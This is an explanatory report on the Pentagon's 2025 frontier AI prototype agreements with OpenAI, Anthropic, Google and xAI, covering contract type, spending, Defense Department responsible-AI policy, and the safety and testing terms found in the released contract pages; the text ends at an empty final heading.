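# The Pentagon's 2025 frontier AI contracts and the leverage of defense buyers

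## What did the Pentagon buy in 2025, and under what kind of contract?

In June and July 2025 the United States Defense Department signed agreements with four American AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The four were OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google, whose models carry the name Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the maker of Grok. All of them build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Under the agreements they would develop prototypes for the military. (The Defense Department also goes by "the Pentagon" and, since September 2025, by "Department of War" in the administration's own usage.)

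Early in 2026 the department set out to extend the work to classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The dispute raised the broader question of how much a military customer can make an AI developer promise about a model's safety, testing and reliability. That depends first on the kind of contract, because the department chose one in which the two sides negotiate nearly every term from scratch.

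### The four awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made all four awards. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), one of its daily lists of new awards, lists the first as agreement HQ0883-25-9-0012 with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, OpenAI's government arm. Four weeks later, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) added Google Public Sector LLC (agreement 0013), Anthropic PBC (0014) and a little-known company called AIQ Phase LLC (0015).

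Apart from names and numbers, the four entries have almost the same wording. Each company is to develop prototype "frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" is the department's word for its own administration). The money comes from research and development funds. CDAO (2025) was more specific in its July 14 announcement, saying that the companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI model carries out a chain of steps, often using other software, instead of answering one question at a time like an ordinary chatbot.

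DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the applications were "yet to be determined" and described the job as scoping and prototyping. Anthropic listed similar work: finding where frontier AI would help most, building working prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on Defense Department data, and exchanging performance data and feedback with the military. So the department was mostly paying for expertise and experiments, rather than a finished product with a specification to check it against. That makes it harder to say in advance what "safe" or "reliable" should mean.

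The military also had ways to get these companies' models outside the four agreements. CDAO was already offering general-purpose models through an Army system and inside data platforms such as Maven Smart System. Anthropic said Claude was running on classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. A safety term in one of the four agreements would not automatically apply to a model the military obtained another way.

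Is AIQ Phase really xAI? Almost certainly, although the department did not connect the two names in its notice. CDAO named its four partners as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The notices contain four agreements with consecutive numbers, and once OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have theirs, only AIQ Phase is left for xAI. On the same day xAI announced a Pentagon contract of up to $200 million, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) records. HigherGov's *AIQ Phase*, a page of federal registration data, adds that AIQ Phase is a Wyoming company, founded in May 2024, which registered to do federal business on July 1, 2025, two weeks before the award. An anonymous online dossier, Ithildin's *xAI*, places its registered address at an xAI office in Palo Alto. The dossier muddles some dates, and HigherGov gives San Francisco as the headquarters, so the address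 is only a lead. The elimination argument doesn't need it. (Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and according to Quartz the business now goes by SpaceXAI.)

The June notice and CDAO's July announcement both list OpenAI, but they refer to the same contract. DefenseScoop reported in July that OpenAI had received the first contract of the same effort the month before. The Intercept dates all four agreements to July, which is a month late for OpenAI.

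### Ceiling and obligation

The $200 million in the headlines is a ceiling, the most the department may spend under each agreement, and it does not commit the department to spend anything. At signing, the department obligated, or legally committed to pay, $1,999,998 on each of the four awards, just under 1 percent of the ceiling. Obligations across the four awards totaled $7,999,992, against combined ceilings of $800 million.

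| Agreement | Company in the notice | Ceiling | Obligation, with date of latest record | Term in award data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ0883-25-9-0012 | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | $200 million | $1,999,999 (March 2026) | June 16, 2025 to June 15, 2027 |
| HQ0883-25-9-0013 | Google Public Sector LLC | $200 million | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 |
| HQ0883-25-9-0014 | Anthropic PBC | $200 million | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 |
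| HQ0883-25-9-0015 | AIQ Phase LLC (xAI) | $200 million | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 |

The OpenAI figure comes from HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, which reflects changes up to March 31, 2026. The figure is one dollar higher than at signing, and the end date has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The extra dollar may be a token sum attached to the extension, but the data don't include a reason for it.

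On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed a new version of the agreement, allowing its models on classified networks, as The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports. A month later, the award data still showed no significant new money. Payment for the expanded work may run through another award or reach the public data late. For the other three companies, HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015* end in August 2025, so they do not rule out later obligations.

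Gaps this wide between ceiling and obligation also occur outside AI. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, gives a much larger example. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, but had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025, after technical trouble and a cut in the program's scale. Small agreements can also carry more committed money than famous ones. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI for what HigherGov's *HB00012690001* calls "AI platform training", much more than had been obligated under the company's $200 million agreement by the following March.

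The department gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for every award, while Anthropic describes its agreement as lasting two years. The award data support Anthropic's description, because by August 2025 they listed the three July agreements as running to July 2027. An amendment added a second year to OpenAI's original one-year term. The dates probably differ because an estimated completion date is a forecast of when the work will end, and an agreement can stay open past it, though the notices do not include an explanation.

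### How a prototype agreement works

The department labels all four awards "prototype, other transaction agreement". An other transaction agreement, or OTA, is a contract outside the standard federal procurement rules. Some coverage used terms from a different kind of contract. *Pentagon Awards AI Contracts to OpenAI, xAI, Google, and Anthropic*, an article on AiNews.com, described up to $200 million "in task orders", a term that fits an indefinite-delivery contract. Under that kind of contract, the buyer fixes the terms and a maximum, then places orders as needs arise. The department lists several indefinite-delivery contracts on the same page as the July awards and labels each one as such. The difference matters because an ordinary indefinite-delivery contract is subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's standard rulebook for buying, and includes the clauses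 it requires.

The legal authority for prototype OTAs is 10 U.S.C. § 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. Someone at CDAO who wanted to use it in the summer of 2025 had to complete roughly the following steps.

The project must count as a prototype. Congress defined the term broadly to include a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so adapting an existing commercial language model to military staff work qualifies.

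Next comes eligibility. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- a nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent;
- all significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- at least a third of the cost comes from outside the federal government;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the deal.

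HigherGov lists significant nontraditional participation and no outside funding for all four awards, which points to the first or second condition. A firm is nontraditional, roughly, if it has not in the past year performed defense work subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. The term has little to do with size, and GAO's list of the largest OTA recipients classifies Microsoft as nontraditional.

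If the department expects a prototype project to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million, including options, the head of the contracting office must determine in writing that the project is eligible and that an OTA is essential to its success. The senior procurement executive made this decision until December 2024, when Congress moved it to the head of the contracting office, who cannot delegate it. There is no mention of such a determination in the notices for the four awards.

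The department must also use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", a soft standard. HigherGov lists all four awards as competed, through a program solicitation, with the number of bidders "not applicable". How open the contest was is less clear, at least for xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that the company was a late addition which the department had not considered before March 2025, according to Sen. Warren's office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*. (The title refers to antisemitic posts that Grok produced that summer.)

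The parties then negotiate from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper", because the FAR does not govern OTAs. An agreements officer, an official with special training and authority to sign OTAs, decides which terms the government needs. The government can show a company draft language, take its comments and revise the text with it, whereas the rules for competitive FAR purchases restrict what officials and bidders may say to each other. The FAR's formal requests for proposals and source-selection procedures do not apply to OTAs, nor do its standard clauses on termination and access to cost data.

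Some rules still apply to OTAs, including the procurement ethics rules, which Congress kept in force. Agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments must also let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the parties' records, though there are several exceptions and the requirement can be waived. But a companion section of the U.S. Code protects certain OTA information from compelled release under the Freedom of Information Act for five years, which is one reason outsiders may struggle to learn what the parties agreed to.

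The large sums come in the last step, production. If the department used competitive procedures to choose the participants, and they successfully complete the prototype, it may give them a production contract without a new competition, even if the original solicitation never mentioned production. For a production deal above $100 million, a senior official must find that using the authority is essential to critical national security objectives and must notify the congressional defense committees. In one example from the list that carried OpenAI's award, the Navy gave Booz Allen Hamilton a contract of up to $96 million for shipboard wireless networks, without competition, based on an earlier prototype OTA. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its own project was structured to lead to possible follow-on production.

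If the xAI prototype award was not fully competitive, any later production award made to the company without competition would also be in doubt, because it would depend on the claim that the first selection was competitive.

### What GAO found

The Defense Department's spending commitments through OTAs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, mostly for prototypes, according to GAO. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made OTAs the default for programs on the department's software acquisition track. An executive order in April directed the department to prefer them, so CDAO was following policy when it chose one.

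Officials who had used OTAs generally liked them for prototyping. They told GAO that OTAs were faster to award, made it easier to change course and gave access to companies that avoid standard government contracts. But ten of the 18 weapon programs in GAO's sample had moved or planned to move to FAR contracts for later development and production, for reasons that bear on leverage. Under the FAR, the government can end a contract unilaterally, but the contractor generally cannot. Some OTAs also let the contractor end the agreement without the government's consent. FAR clauses can also force a company to justify its costs, and one official who had signed a production OTA thought the government would have got a better deal with those clauses.

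GAO chose those programs from Army and Space Force weapons, so the sample provides little direct evidence about language models. But GAO also found that the production OTAs the department does sign tend to be for software, IT systems and modified commercial products, a description that fits AI models. If the four prototypes lead to production, the department could well keep them under negotiated terms and never get the FAR's default protections.

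GAO also found that OTAs depend on experienced agreements officers, and that one part of the department had turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked such officers. The department also does not know how often prototypes lead to production. When GAO checked 48 follow-on production contracts that officials had reported as FAR contracts for fiscal year 2023, only seven were. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology firms, did keep count. It awarded 450 prototype OTAs from 2016 through 2023 and moved 62 projects, about 14 percent, into production. On that record, a company that signs a prototype agreement cannot count on a production deal.

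The protections that officials missed in OTAs mostly concern money and the right to end the agreement. None of those on GAO's list would test whether a language model invents facts or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a document. So the choice of an OTA over a FAR contract does not by itself explain the presence or absence of AI safety terms. An agreements officer can require an independent test before deployment, so the contract type is no excuse for omitting one. But an officer who doesn't think of it or loses the argument can leave it out without breaking a procurement rule. The company can propose conditions too. By OpenAI's own account in June 2025, all uses under its agreement had to be consistent with its usage policies, which then prohibited using its services to develop or use weapons.

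Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, calls the result "regulation by contract" in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). In her view, deals between the Pentagon and technology companies, rather than laws or regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI, and contracts may be poorly suited to the task.

### Buyer leverage and safety conditions

Buyer leverage is a customer's ability to get a supplier to accept terms it would not otherwise offer. Anthropic already advertised rigorous safety testing and strict usage policies when it announced its award, so a clause requiring it to continue them might be worth having but would be weak evidence of the Pentagon's leverage. A customer can also use leverage to reduce safety, by getting the supplier to remove safeguards.

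On paper, the department's strongest leverage comes from the 99 percent of each ceiling it had not committed and the production deal it could award without competition. The department also decides whether a prototype has succeeded. Section 4022 does not define success, and GAO says the prototype agreement provides the criteria. A buyer could therefore make passing a safety test one of the criteria and withhold production until the model passes. But $2 million is a small sum for companies of this size, and a supplier with a right to withdraw can exercise that right.

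A safety condition is a contract term that requires a developer to test, document, limit, secure or report on its model, or to meet a performance threshold. These terms can apply at any stage of a model's life. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues for oversight throughout acquisition, training, refinement and deployment. The table lists the main kinds of safety condition and, for each, the drafting choice that would make it ineffective.

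| Kind of condition | A strong version | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Independent testers try the model on agreed military tasks before anyone relies on it | The developer chooses the tests and reports its own results |
| Performance threshold | The model must stay under a stated error rate before payment or deployment | The text asks for "reliable" output and gives no number |
| Documentation | The developer hands over evaluation results and known failure modes for each version | The developer gives general briefings |
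| Limits on use | The text names forbidden uses, or actions that need human approval | A lawful-use clause lets the government do anything the law allows, whatever the developer's policy |
| Security | The system needs an authorization to operate, the official decision that it is secure enough for a government network | The review covers the network and ignores how the model behaves |
| Reporting | The developer must report incidents and model changes by a deadline | The developer reports when it sees fit |

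Targets for a model's refusal rate, the share of requests it declines to carry out, are hard to classify this way. A contract could require a higher rate or a lower one. A medic or an intelligence analyst has good reason to want a model that will discuss wounds or weapons, and for them a lower rate makes the model more reliable. But the same target could also remove refusals that were there to prevent harm. Because the rate alone doesn't show which refusals were removed, the contract would have to specify which requests the model should still refuse and who checks that it does.

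## What had the department promised about responsible AI before the awards?

When the department announced the last three awards on July 14, 2025, it had had written policies on responsible AI for more than five years. Nearly all of them were instructions to the department's own staff. A promise in those documents could bind OpenAI or xAI only if an official made it a term of the agreement.

### The five principles

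The Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in a memorandum of February 21, 2020. According to CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a website with guidance for AI projects, no other military had done so before. The principles cover combat and office work alike. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its directive on autonomous weapons, reprints all five:

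- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology well enough for their work, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergoes testing for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses, throughout its life.
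- Governable: the department designs AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that people can switch off a system that misbehaves.

Every one of these is a statement about the department, its personnel or its AI. None mentions suppliers.

They also fit a purpose-built system better than a commercial developer's general-purpose model. The department can't "design and engineer" a model that a company has already trained, and it can audit the training data only if the company agrees. The reliability principle depends on a defined use, but OpenAI's spokesperson said the applications under the first award were yet to be determined. Officials could still have set a reliability test for each prototype after choosing its task, but they could hardly have written all the tests at signing.

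### Worksheets and toolkits

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) was early to apply the principles to commercial technology. It began working them into its prototype projects in March 2020 and published guidelines in November 2021, according to its *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). The guidelines consist of worksheets for planning, development and deployment. A DIU spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) called them "highly prescriptive and rooted in action".

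The DIU guidelines are the closest of the pre-2025 documents to the situation of the four awards, in which commercial companies build prototypes for the military. Their intended users include vendors, program managers and government partners. But DIU described the guidelines as a "process of inquiry", and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021) presented them as a way to gauge whether a program aligns with the principles. Filling in a worksheet doesn't bind a company to its answers unless the agreement turns them into commitments. DIU's technical director for AI, Jared Dunnmon, also told Federal News Network that the guidelines were aimed at DIU specifically, and the 2025 awards came from CDAO.

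In June 2022 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the work of applying the principles into 64 "lines of effort". Teams across the department and the military services were responsible for these tasks, and CDAO coordinated them. The strategy therefore assigned offices work on tools and processes but imposed no obligations on suppliers.

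CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* promised an acquisition toolkit "with standardized contract language" in the near future. In September 2025, after all four awards, the page still described the toolkit as a plan. The page may have been out of date, so this doesn't prove that nobody in the department had drafted such clauses, but it suggests that CDAO had no standard set publicly available when it negotiated with the four companies.

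The toolkit appeared in November 2023. A project team starts by writing down the risks of its system as short "statements of concern". The team then decides how to measure each one, tries to reduce it, evaluates the result, records what it did and keeps monitoring after deployment. Some questions are labeled "gate", meaning that the team should settle them before moving on. Each project sets its own thresholds, because its staff are supposed to know what is appropriate for the task.

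CDAO's launch announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), called the toolkit "a voluntary process", and the toolkit's own site disclaims any "legal or policy authority". The same site quotes Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, on responsible AI: "it's the only kind of AI that we do". Project leaders had a practical reason to use the toolkit, since the records it produces help with legal reviews and with getting an authorization to operate. But a team could skip it without breaking a rule, and suppliers had no duty to help fill it in.

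A version for generative AI, which produces text or images, followed in December 2024. It added 33 tools and a screening guide to help teams decide whether generative AI suited the job at all. CDAO explained in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) that the toolkit put into practice a memorandum with guidance for the department's components. CDAO addressed the tools to project leaders, and its announcement doesn't mention duties for suppliers or contract clauses.

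### The weapons directive

Directive 3000.09, the January 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, was stricter than any of the toolkits. It binds every organization in the department. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Unless such a weapon is exempt, as certain defenses against incoming attacks are, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

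For a weapon that contains AI, the 2020 principles are part of that review. Officials must verify at the first approval that plans exist to keep the AI consistent with the principles, and at the second that its deployment and use will be consistent with them. The directive also requires realistic testing "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so a program can't avoid testing by choosing an OTA. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

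Little of this would apply to an ordinary language model. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything else that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover a model that drafts supply orders. It would cover a model built into a weapon to pick out possible targets, with an operator choosing which to attack. That model would need rigorous testing but not the senior review, because the directive treats such a weapon as semi-autonomous. A chatbot that advises a planner about targets from an office computer is harder to classify, but the directive probably does not cover it unless the department counts it as part of a weapon system.

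The directive has no clause for suppliers to sign, but it directs CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. This suggests that the drafters did not think the principles were testable as written.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, and experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out that it forbids no such weapon. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review under the directive's 2012 version, and in January 2023 a defense official would not discuss individual systems, as Human Rights Watch noted. Perhaps no weapon had needed the review, or perhaps the reviews were secret, but in either case outsiders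 could not check whether the review had ever blocked a weapon.

### The national security memorandum

President Biden signed the broadest of these policies, known as NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. It covered AI in national security systems, roughly the government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. The memorandum was still formally in effect when CDAO made the awards; President Trump rescinded it in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

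The detailed rules are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It bans some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, or removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It labels other uses "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, safety or civil liberties, among other things.

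Before a high-impact use, an agency had to write a risk assessment and test the system in a realistic context, "or else the agency should not use the AI system". It also had to train the operators and, where feasible, get an evaluation from someone not involved in developing the system. The deadline for starting these practices was in April 2025, before the first of the four awards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year and renew the waiver. The Secretary of Defense had to publish the number of waivers each year.

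All of these duties fell on agencies. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy, classifies the framework as applying mainly to government. The framework doesn't cover tests done only to decide whether to buy a vendor's product, so CDAO could sign the four agreements first and face the testing requirement when someone wanted to put a model to high-impact use. The rule on training data comes closest to placing a duty on developers. An agency that could not see the data had to get "sufficient descriptive information" from the provider. Without a contractual right to that information, the agency would depend on the provider's willingness to share it.

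NSM-25 was meant to change contracts. Section 4.1 of Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directs the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to set up a working group on buying AI. The group had 210 days, until May 22, 2025, to recommend changes to federal procurement rules (the FAR), including objective metrics for the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems. Even if the group reported on time, its recommendations would have had no direct effect on the four awards, because the FAR does not govern OTAs. CDAO could still have used the recommended wording in its agreements.

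Both documents also contain a standard disclaimer that they create no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a citizen or a losing bidder could not sue an agency for skipping a test. The disclaimer does not stop the government from writing the same test into a contract and holding a supplier to it.

### Did acquisition staff have guidance?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that, as of June 2023, the department had issued no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and had neither concrete plans nor a timeline for writing any. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no guidance of their own either, though military officials said it would help. One reason was that when the department created CDAO in late 2021, it paused work on the guidance until the new office had a clearer plan, as DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies, says GAO*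 (2023) reported.

Individual defense programs offered officials some help. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *AI Acquisition Guidebook* (2022), from a joint program of the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave them a reading list that included an executive order on trustworthy AI and noted that the order did not apply to AI used in defense. CDAO's Tradewind, a marketplace meant to speed up AI purchases, offered advice on negotiating contracts. GAO singled out its advice on intellectual property and data rights, which matter a great deal to a buyer but do not affect a model's accuracy.

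GAO made one recommendation to the department and one to each of the three military departments, and the Pentagon agreed with all four. CDAO then planned to publish a formal instruction on acquiring AI by September 2024, and the services would base their own guidance on the department's. GAO's tracker lists all four recommendations as open, but its notes date from around the end of 2023, so they don't show whether the instruction appeared before the awards. CDAO may have since decided it didn't need one. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD CDAO Rethinks Adopting Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance* reports that a CDAO official, Palmieri, pointed to Tradewind and the office's other existing ways of buying.

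CDAO probably knew more about AI than any other buyer in the department, so a lack of general guidance would have mattered less to its negotiators than to a contracting office buying its first language model. They would still have had to work out for themselves how to turn principles into contract clauses.

### Turning "reliable" into a contract term

Suppose an intelligence office wants a frontier AI model to summarize reports for its analysts, and suppose its officials take the reliability principle seriously. (The figures below are invented for illustration.)

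Following the policy, the office first defines the use and then tests the AI within it. It might choose English-language reports of up to ten pages, summarized in 200 words for an analyst who can open the original. Under the NSM-25 framework, using AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis is presumed to be high-impact, and sending out analysis based only on AI output without a clear warning is forbidden. The office avoids both the presumption and the ban if an analyst checks the originals, although the use could still be high-impact if a dangerous decision rested on the summary.

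The solicitation, the document that invites companies to compete, comes next. CDAO's toolkit describes a process in which users state a need, a requirements owner translates it into functions, and acquisition staff translate those into performance specifications. For summaries, the specification has to define an error. It could count a summary as a failure if it invents a fact, reverses a meaning or drops a source's warning about doubtful information, and require that fewer than 2 percent of summaries fail. Officials can also ask for this test after choosing a company, but by then they can no longer threaten to pick a competitor that would accept it.

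The two sides then negotiate the clause. They must agree on who selects the reports, who grades the summaries, whether the developer sees the test material beforehand and whether a new version of the model has to pass again. Retesting matters because developers update commercial models often, and a result for the old version may not hold for the new one.

Testing a model against the 2 percent limit requires care. Suppose experts grade 400 randomly chosen summaries, and the model passes if at most three are failures. If failures are independent, a model with a true failure rate of 2 percent has only about a 4 percent chance of passing, which protects the buyer. But a model with a true rate of 1 percent, half the limit, passes only 43 percent of the time. A model needs a true rate of half a percent to pass 86 percent of the time.

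A developer that understands this will ask for a looser threshold or a larger sample, which may be reasonable. A larger sample takes more of the experts' time, and the contract has to specify who pays for that time. The office also needs a second measure that tracks important omissions, because a model could avoid most factual errors by writing vague summaries.

Finally, the agreement needs a remedy for a failed test, because without one the office may still have to pay for a model it knows is unreliable. The government might withhold a payment until the developer fixes the problem and passes a retest. Or the agreement might make passing the test one of the prototype's success criteria, so that a developer that fails could lose the production deal.

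### Internal discipline or supplier obligation

The office in this example could also run the test without any clause and refuse to use a model that failed, which would protect soldiers and analysts without a lawsuit. The principles gave officials grounds for that refusal, which is the best argument that they imposed real discipline inside the department. Directive 3000.09 made them part of a review that could block a weapon, and agencies were directed under the NSM-25 framework not to use a high-impact system that had not passed realistic tests. DIU had also tried the principles on actual prototypes before it published anything.

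As written, the principles were never enforceable against suppliers. The 2020 principles are addressed to the department. The toolkits were voluntary, the standard contract language was still only planned, and NSM-25 left the testing of military uses to the agencies. None of these policies by itself gave the government a claim against a developer whose model failed.

The first reading is more persuasive for weapons, where named officials had to sign an approval, than for a headquarters chatbot, where much depended on whether a project leader chose to use the toolkit. Even for weapons, the public evidence shows what officials were required to do, but very little about whether they did it.

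Internal rules can still help a buyer bargain. An official who isn't allowed to field a model without test results and some account of its training data has a good reason to demand both, and can truthfully tell the developer that the deal is useless without them. But the official has to demand them before signing, because afterwards the developer can refuse to hand over anything the agreement doesn't require. The department would then have to choose between a model it can't properly check and no model.

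## What safety, testing or reliability conditions did the 2025 contracts contain?

Under their 2025 agreements, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had to brief the Defense Department on how well their models performed, help it forecast the risks of future models and run exercises with its staff. This work could help the department use AI more safely, but The Intercept, which obtained the contract text, reported no maximum error rate, no test a model had to pass before soldiers relied on it, and no penalty for failure. The government redacted so much of the paperwork that it could still contain some of those terms.

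### The lawsuit and the released pages

The text of the agreements was not public for more than a year. The Intercept sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). The government released more than 400 pages, which LASST has posted online. The Intercept described them in two articles on September 8, 2026.

The pages contain the original agreements and later amendments. They also include a 2026 contract that allows OpenAI's models on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other contractors when the articles appeared. The government heavily redacted many of the pages. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality for redacting the descriptions of work it added to the agreements as the project grew.

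At least one of the released documents, an early 2026 amendment that describes OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", may be only a draft. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the amendment was the signed version, then withdrew that statement, and days later told The Intercept that it was not the final text. OpenAI calls it an early draft. If the government released one draft by mistake, it could have released others, although neither the department nor the companies appear to have disputed the 2025 texts.

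The Intercept is also not neutral. It sued the Pentagon for these records and has a separate copyright suit against OpenAI, which it discloses in both articles. Its quotations from the agreements are therefore better evidence than its description of the relationship as "surprisingly intimate".

### What the companies agreed to do

The prototypes were supposed to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That could cover almost any work in the armed forces, and the applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to warfighting and automated decisions. Much of the wording The Intercept quotes appears in all four agreements.

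Each agreement has an "information sharing" provision, which covers exchanges in both directions and accounts for a good part of the work. The companies give the department access to their best language models and comment on its plans for adopting AI. They also brief it on model performance, case studies of how people use frontier AI, and where the technology is heading. Google had the additional task of briefing the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings would be classified.

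In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, the department's plans for AI, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", which are sets of test tasks for scoring a model. These datasets may be the provision's most useful item for reliability, because a public benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can read an Army maintenance log. But a developer that has the test tasks can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and its model's score then exaggerates how well it will do on new logs. The department would need to withhold a second set of tasks from the developer, and The Intercept's articles don't mention one.

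The companies also agreed to give presentations to military staff. According to one document, Google would lead several seminars on deploying AI responsibly. The Intercept gives Google as an example, so the other companies may have had similar assignments. The department already had its own AI principles and a toolkit for applying them, but its staff could still learn about the particular weaknesses of a model from its developer. A seminar can make an officer more careful with a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't change the chatbot.

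Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which people talk through how they would respond to an imagined situation. A facilitator might tell a supply unit that its AI planner has sent fuel to the wrong port, then ask who would notice and who could stop the shipment. The exercise can reveal that nobody is responsible for catching the error, but it can't measure how often the planner makes such errors.

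The work also included "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what could go wrong with future models and brainstorming how someone might use AI to do harm. According to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI*, Anthropic was to work with defense experts to anticipate and mitigate potential adversarial uses of AI. So at least some of the forecasting concerned what enemies might do with AI, not whether Claude makes mistakes.

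The hands-on work was building prototypes. All four agreements describe "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This usually means that military staff try a model on their work, the developer studies where it falls short and adjusts the model or the software around it, and the staff try again. Anthropic expected to fine-tune its prototypes on defense data. Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a military task, but it can also weaken safeguards that the developer tested in the original version, so the tuned model needs its own safety tests.

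The mention of autonomous systems has drawn criticism from Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war. She told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI kept proclaiming "red lines" against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after signing contracts to build autonomous systems. In her view, this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they placed on the military. The phrase is weak evidence of a broken promise, because an autonomous system can be a supply drone or a program that defends a network. The department's weapons directive would apply only if the system were part of a weapon, which the quoted text does not rule out.

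### How would the department judge success?

Each agreement had to include its own criteria for success, and a production contract could depend on meeting them. The Intercept did not report the criteria in any of the four agreements.

The stated purpose lists military advantage, military utility and better decisions as alternatives, so a prototype that makes a staff office faster would serve that purpose even if no one had measured its errors. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* recounts that military leaders earlier praised Project Maven, which uses AI to interpret drone and satellite images, because it let them find and attack targets much faster. That speed is a real military benefit, but a fast system can still identify the wrong target.

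The department's notice, as HigherGov reproduces it, calls the OpenAI award a "fixed amount" agreement. In such agreements, the government typically pays set sums as the company reaches agreed milestones. A milestone could be a passed reliability test, a completed report or a series of briefings. Because the milestones are unpublished, the payment structure alone doesn't show whether any payment depended on how a model behaved.

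The department may also have relied on end users to try a prototype and judge whether it met their needs. This would be a sensible criterion for a project that began without fixed applications, because users can catch problems that a developer might miss. A logistics officer, for example, will quickly notice that a plan sends trucks over a bridge that can't carry them. It isn't known whether the agreements required such validation or who would have carried it out.

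Even if they did, user trials are a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 analysts each try a prototype on 25 tasks. A model that fails badly once in 200 tasks has about an 8 percent chance of completing all 500 trials without a bad failure, so the analysts would probably catch it. A model that fails badly once in 1,000 tasks has about a 61 percent chance of doing so. If the department then gives that model 10,000 tasks a month, it should expect about ten bad failures a month.

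The calculation also assumes that users notice failures. An analyst who reads only the AI's summary of an intelligence report can't tell that it left out a warning about the source. To catch such omissions, someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the original reports, which is closer to a formal test than a user trial.

### Which conditions appear in the text?

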